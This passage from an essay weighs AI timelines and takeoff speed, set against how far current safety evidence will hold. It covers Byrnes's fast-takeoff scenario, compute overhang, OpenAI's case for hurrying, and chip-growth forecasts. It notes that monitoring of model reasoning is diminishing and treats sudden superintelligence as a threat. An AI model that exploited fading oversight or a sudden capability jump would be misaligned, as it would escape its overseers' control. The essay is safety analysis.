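Even if developers stay with language models, the models' reasoning may not remain readable. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki wrote in September that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring this reasoning is "progressively diminishing". This safety trend could therefore reverse on a short timeline too, which weakens the case that a long one is especially dangerous.

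### A late discovery and a fast takeoff

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the researcher Steven Byrnes describes a much more abrupt change. He doesn't expect language models ever to become superintelligent. He expects someone to discover a simpler and far more powerful method that works like the human brain, probably in 5 to 25 years, though he says nobody really knows. He cites the human cortex as evidence that such a method exists. He regards the cortex as more or less a single learning algorithm, and people have used it to learn farming, science and rocketry without the algorithm having to change.

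Byrnes thinks the new method will take a lot of work before it does anything impressive, but he guesses that getting from there to superintelligence will take only 0 to 30 person-years, whereas the *AI 2027* scenario assumes millions. Language models reach human level quickly by imitating human text, but it is unclear how to take them much further. A brain-like system would have to work most things out for itself, and Byrnes argues that a system that could reach human level this way could keep improving. The change from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent might take two years at most, or happen within a single training run.

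He also thinks one gaming graphics card might have enough computing power to train a human-level system. If so, tens of thousands of groups could do it, and rules that track giant data centres would miss most of them. The takeoff would be sharp even without AI doing AI research, because improving the system would be so easy.

In this scenario, AI progress plateaus for a long time and then jumps, and Byrnes expects little of what people learned about language models to transfer. A field that needed 2.2 years to replace half its knowledge would have two years or less. He therefore wants researchers to prepare before the new method looks important, and he thinks this is possible because they can already study brains.

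A commenter on the essay argues that a weak, inefficient version of the method would come first. Companies would probably combine it with language models and run it on huge clusters more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card. The commenter also questions Byrnes's comparison with AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, because going from skilled human to strongly superhuman play probably takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

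Whether that is a lot depends on how much hardware the method needs at first. If a human-level system needs one graphics card, 300 times as much means 300 cards, which a small company could buy. If it needs the largest data centre in the world, and computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, a 30-fold increase takes nearly four years and a 300-fold increase takes more than six. Better algorithms would shorten these times. Byrnes and his critic therefore disagree mainly about how much hardware the first useful version will need, which nobody can measure until the method exists.

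In 2025 the same commenter estimated about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with little hardware would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks. The commenter also estimated about a 10 per cent chance of a jump worth at least two years of progress before AI could do all AI research. This second jump is less extreme than the one Byrnes describes, but still far larger than a six-month safety margin.

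Byrnes compared the missing brain-like method to the Riemann hypothesis, which was then unsolved after decades of effort. The 2026 proof supports his point that a solution can exist for a long time before anyone finds it. But Claude's part in that proof counts against his expectation that language models will only be ordinary research tools, like a programming library. If language models can help find the brain-like method, it may arrive sooner than he expects, and from a large company rather than an obscure group.

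### Whether waiting leaves more idle hardware

A method discovered later could be more dangerous simply because more computing power would be available to run it. Suppose a method would need all of the world's largest data centre today, and the computing power of the largest centre doubles every two years. In twenty years, the method would need only about a thousandth of the largest centre. Whoever found it then could run a thousand copies at once, or train a far larger system straight away. Someone who found it today would have to build up to that size gradually, and people could study each step.

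This is easier to imagine now that companies build at today's scale. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) notes that ChatGPT came five years after the Transformer, and that companies spent most of that time scaling up. Companies have now scaled up, so one that believed in a new method in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train a system the size of a human brain.

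But there won't always be idle hardware when a discovery comes late. If progress depends on many small ideas, researchers use each new generation of chips as it arrives, and no overhang builds up. An overhang builds up when one missing idea holds back progress, or when a ban stops research while chips keep improving. Even after decades of stalled progress, the overhang may be smaller than the calculation suggests, because investors who had lost faith in AI would buy fewer chips.

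Even then, the takeoff might be smooth. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* predicts that companies will look for a new method only once language models stop improving with scale, and that progress will then continue from about the same level at about the same rate. In Byrnes's scenario, by contrast, the new method suddenly overtakes language models.

### OpenAI's case for hurrying

In 2023, Altman preferred short timelines mainly because of the overhang and because he hoped companies would find it easier to coordinate. At the time, only a handful of companies were building the most advanced models, and most took AI risk fairly seriously. Longer timelines might bring in more companies, in more countries, with less interest in safety.

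His argument also requires time during takeoff to be worth more than time beforehand. That seems reasonable, because researchers can learn more from a nearly human-level system than from a weak one. But whether a pause now would help depends on how much more that time is worth. By one guess, pausing research for six months now would shorten takeoff by three months, because chips would keep improving during the pause but algorithms wouldn't. The pause would then be worthwhile unless a month during takeoff was worth more than two months now.

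Some readers of *Planning for AGI and beyond* suspected that OpenAI had decided to move fast and found the reason afterwards, and one pointed out that Altman later tried to raise money for chip factories, which would make any overhang bigger. Another thought that releasing ChatGPT had intensified the race between companies and so made coordination harder. The word "overhang" also caused confusion. If companies in 2023 could still have increased their computing power a great deal, there would have been plenty of hardware available to take advantage of a sudden improvement in algorithms even then.

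Another objection is that companies can't choose a slow takeoff. They can develop AI sooner, but the speed of the takeoff then depends largely on the technology. If a company hurries because it expects a slow takeoff and is wrong, it faces a fast one with less preparation.

According to The Decoder, OpenAI later said it no longer expected AGI to come as one dramatic breakthrough and instead expected steady improvement. But The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"* reports that in early 2026 Altman said there would be "a faster takeoff than I originally thought". On his own account, the world is getting the short timeline without as slow a takeoff as he had expected, which shows that a short timeline doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff. This doesn't prove that hurrying was a mistake, because waiting might have made the takeoff even faster.

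The 2023 essay also said that companies would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. By September 2026, OpenAI's Pachocki thought such a moment was close. Kahn quotes his view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. But he still saw the need for defences against other AI systems as one strong argument for training much smarter models quickly.

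### How likely a long delay looks now

Growth in chip production has already slowed. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, so the number of doublings per year has roughly halved. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. There is no such lull at the largest sites, where the record for computing power in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

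Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what slower growth in computing power would do to METR's time horizon. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute and the quality of algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If $Y$ is the time horizon and $R$ is all the compute used for training and experiments, then

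$$\frac{d\log Y}{dt} = c\,\frac{d\log R}{dt}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Halving the growth rate of compute therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. Using OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which growth slows from about 2028, they predicted that AI would reach a 50 per cent horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones suffer longer delays because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

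Progress since then has overtaken those dates. The best models had a horizon of about a working week in November 2026, and a working month is about two doublings longer. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach a one-month horizon in mid-2027, and at half that pace, in early 2028. A slowdown that starts in 2028 would come too late to delay that much.

The model also doesn't fit the recent past well. Growth in chip sales halved after 2023, but the time horizon started growing faster. This is an imperfect test, because Epoch counts chips that serve customers as well as chips for research, and the effect of a slowdown may take years to appear. But Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume that extra research labour, human or AI, can't make up for a lack of compute. If AI is now responsible for part of the acceleration at Anthropic, that assumption already looks doubtful.

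Christiano told his Toronto audience that progress can't continue at the current pace indefinitely, but that there is "really no evidence" of a slowdown coming in the next four years. BetaKit reports that he also thought it reasonably likely that progress would continue for another ten years before any slowdown. The chip figures are slight evidence for a slowdown. But growth of 2.5-fold a year still multiplies computing power almost a hundredfold in five years, so a chip shortage seems unlikely to delay powerful AI by decades.

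Timelines could be longer if AI still needs an important new idea, and benchmark trends wouldn't necessarily reveal this. Chess programs get better every year but will never be able to run a company, and language models might likewise keep improving at some things while staying bad at others that matter. The missing idea might still arrive soon. *New Paradigms Won't Save You* applies a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, which says that something that has lasted $a$ years has a $t/(a+t)$ chance of ending within the next $t$ years. The Transformer is nine years old, which gives a 25 per cent chance of an equally important idea within three years and a 69 per cent chance within twenty. For an idea as important as modern deep learning, which is sixteen years old, the chance within twenty years is 56 per cent.

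The rule is very crude. In 2018, a year after the Transformer appeared, it would have given a 50% chance of an equally important idea by 2019. But it is a useful reminder that doubting language models is not enough reason to assume powerful AI is safely far away.

People could also deliberately delay AI progress for a long time. Pachocki expects progress to depend increasingly on whether developers trust their monitoring, and developers or their governments may decide that it can't be trusted. A deliberate delay would probably be the best kind of long timeline for safety, because the technology would stay familiar while people learned more about it. But if chips kept improving during a ban, they could create an overhang of computing power that would allow sudden progress once the ban ended.

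80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how experts pushed back their AGI forecasts in 2025, before many of them began, in early 2026, to predict an imminent intelligence explosion. At the end of 2026, a delay of decades looks unlikely, but expert opinion could shift again, since it changed so much within a year.

### What today's safety evidence would be worth

How useful today's evidence is depends more on whether the dangerous system is still recognisably a language model than on when it arrives. Timelines matter mainly because a long one makes it less likely that the system will be a language model. Sudden jumps in progress matter because they leave less time to find out which lessons no longer apply. The table gives the most probable version of each case, but a new method could arrive soon, or language models could remain in use for decades.

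| Case | How it probably happens | Evidence that carries over | Evidence that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon and smooth | Language models keep improving, increasingly through their own research | Most of it, including records of recent incidents, fixes for known faults and tests of the previous model | Checks that need people to understand the work, and readable reasoning if it keeps fading |
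| Soon and sudden | A new training method runs on chips companies already own | Security, limits on what agents can access and, if the system starts from a language model, some of what it learned from human writing | Safety margins based on trends, and tests of much weaker models |
| Late and smooth | Chips run short, or people agree to slow down, and the technology changes gradually | Methods that researchers have had time to test and replace as models changed | Measurements of today's models, which will be decades old |
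| Late and sudden | Language models stall and someone finds a different method | Secure test environments, general theory, research on brains, and institutions that have stayed prepared | Language models' good behaviour, readable reasoning, and possibly rules that track large data centres |
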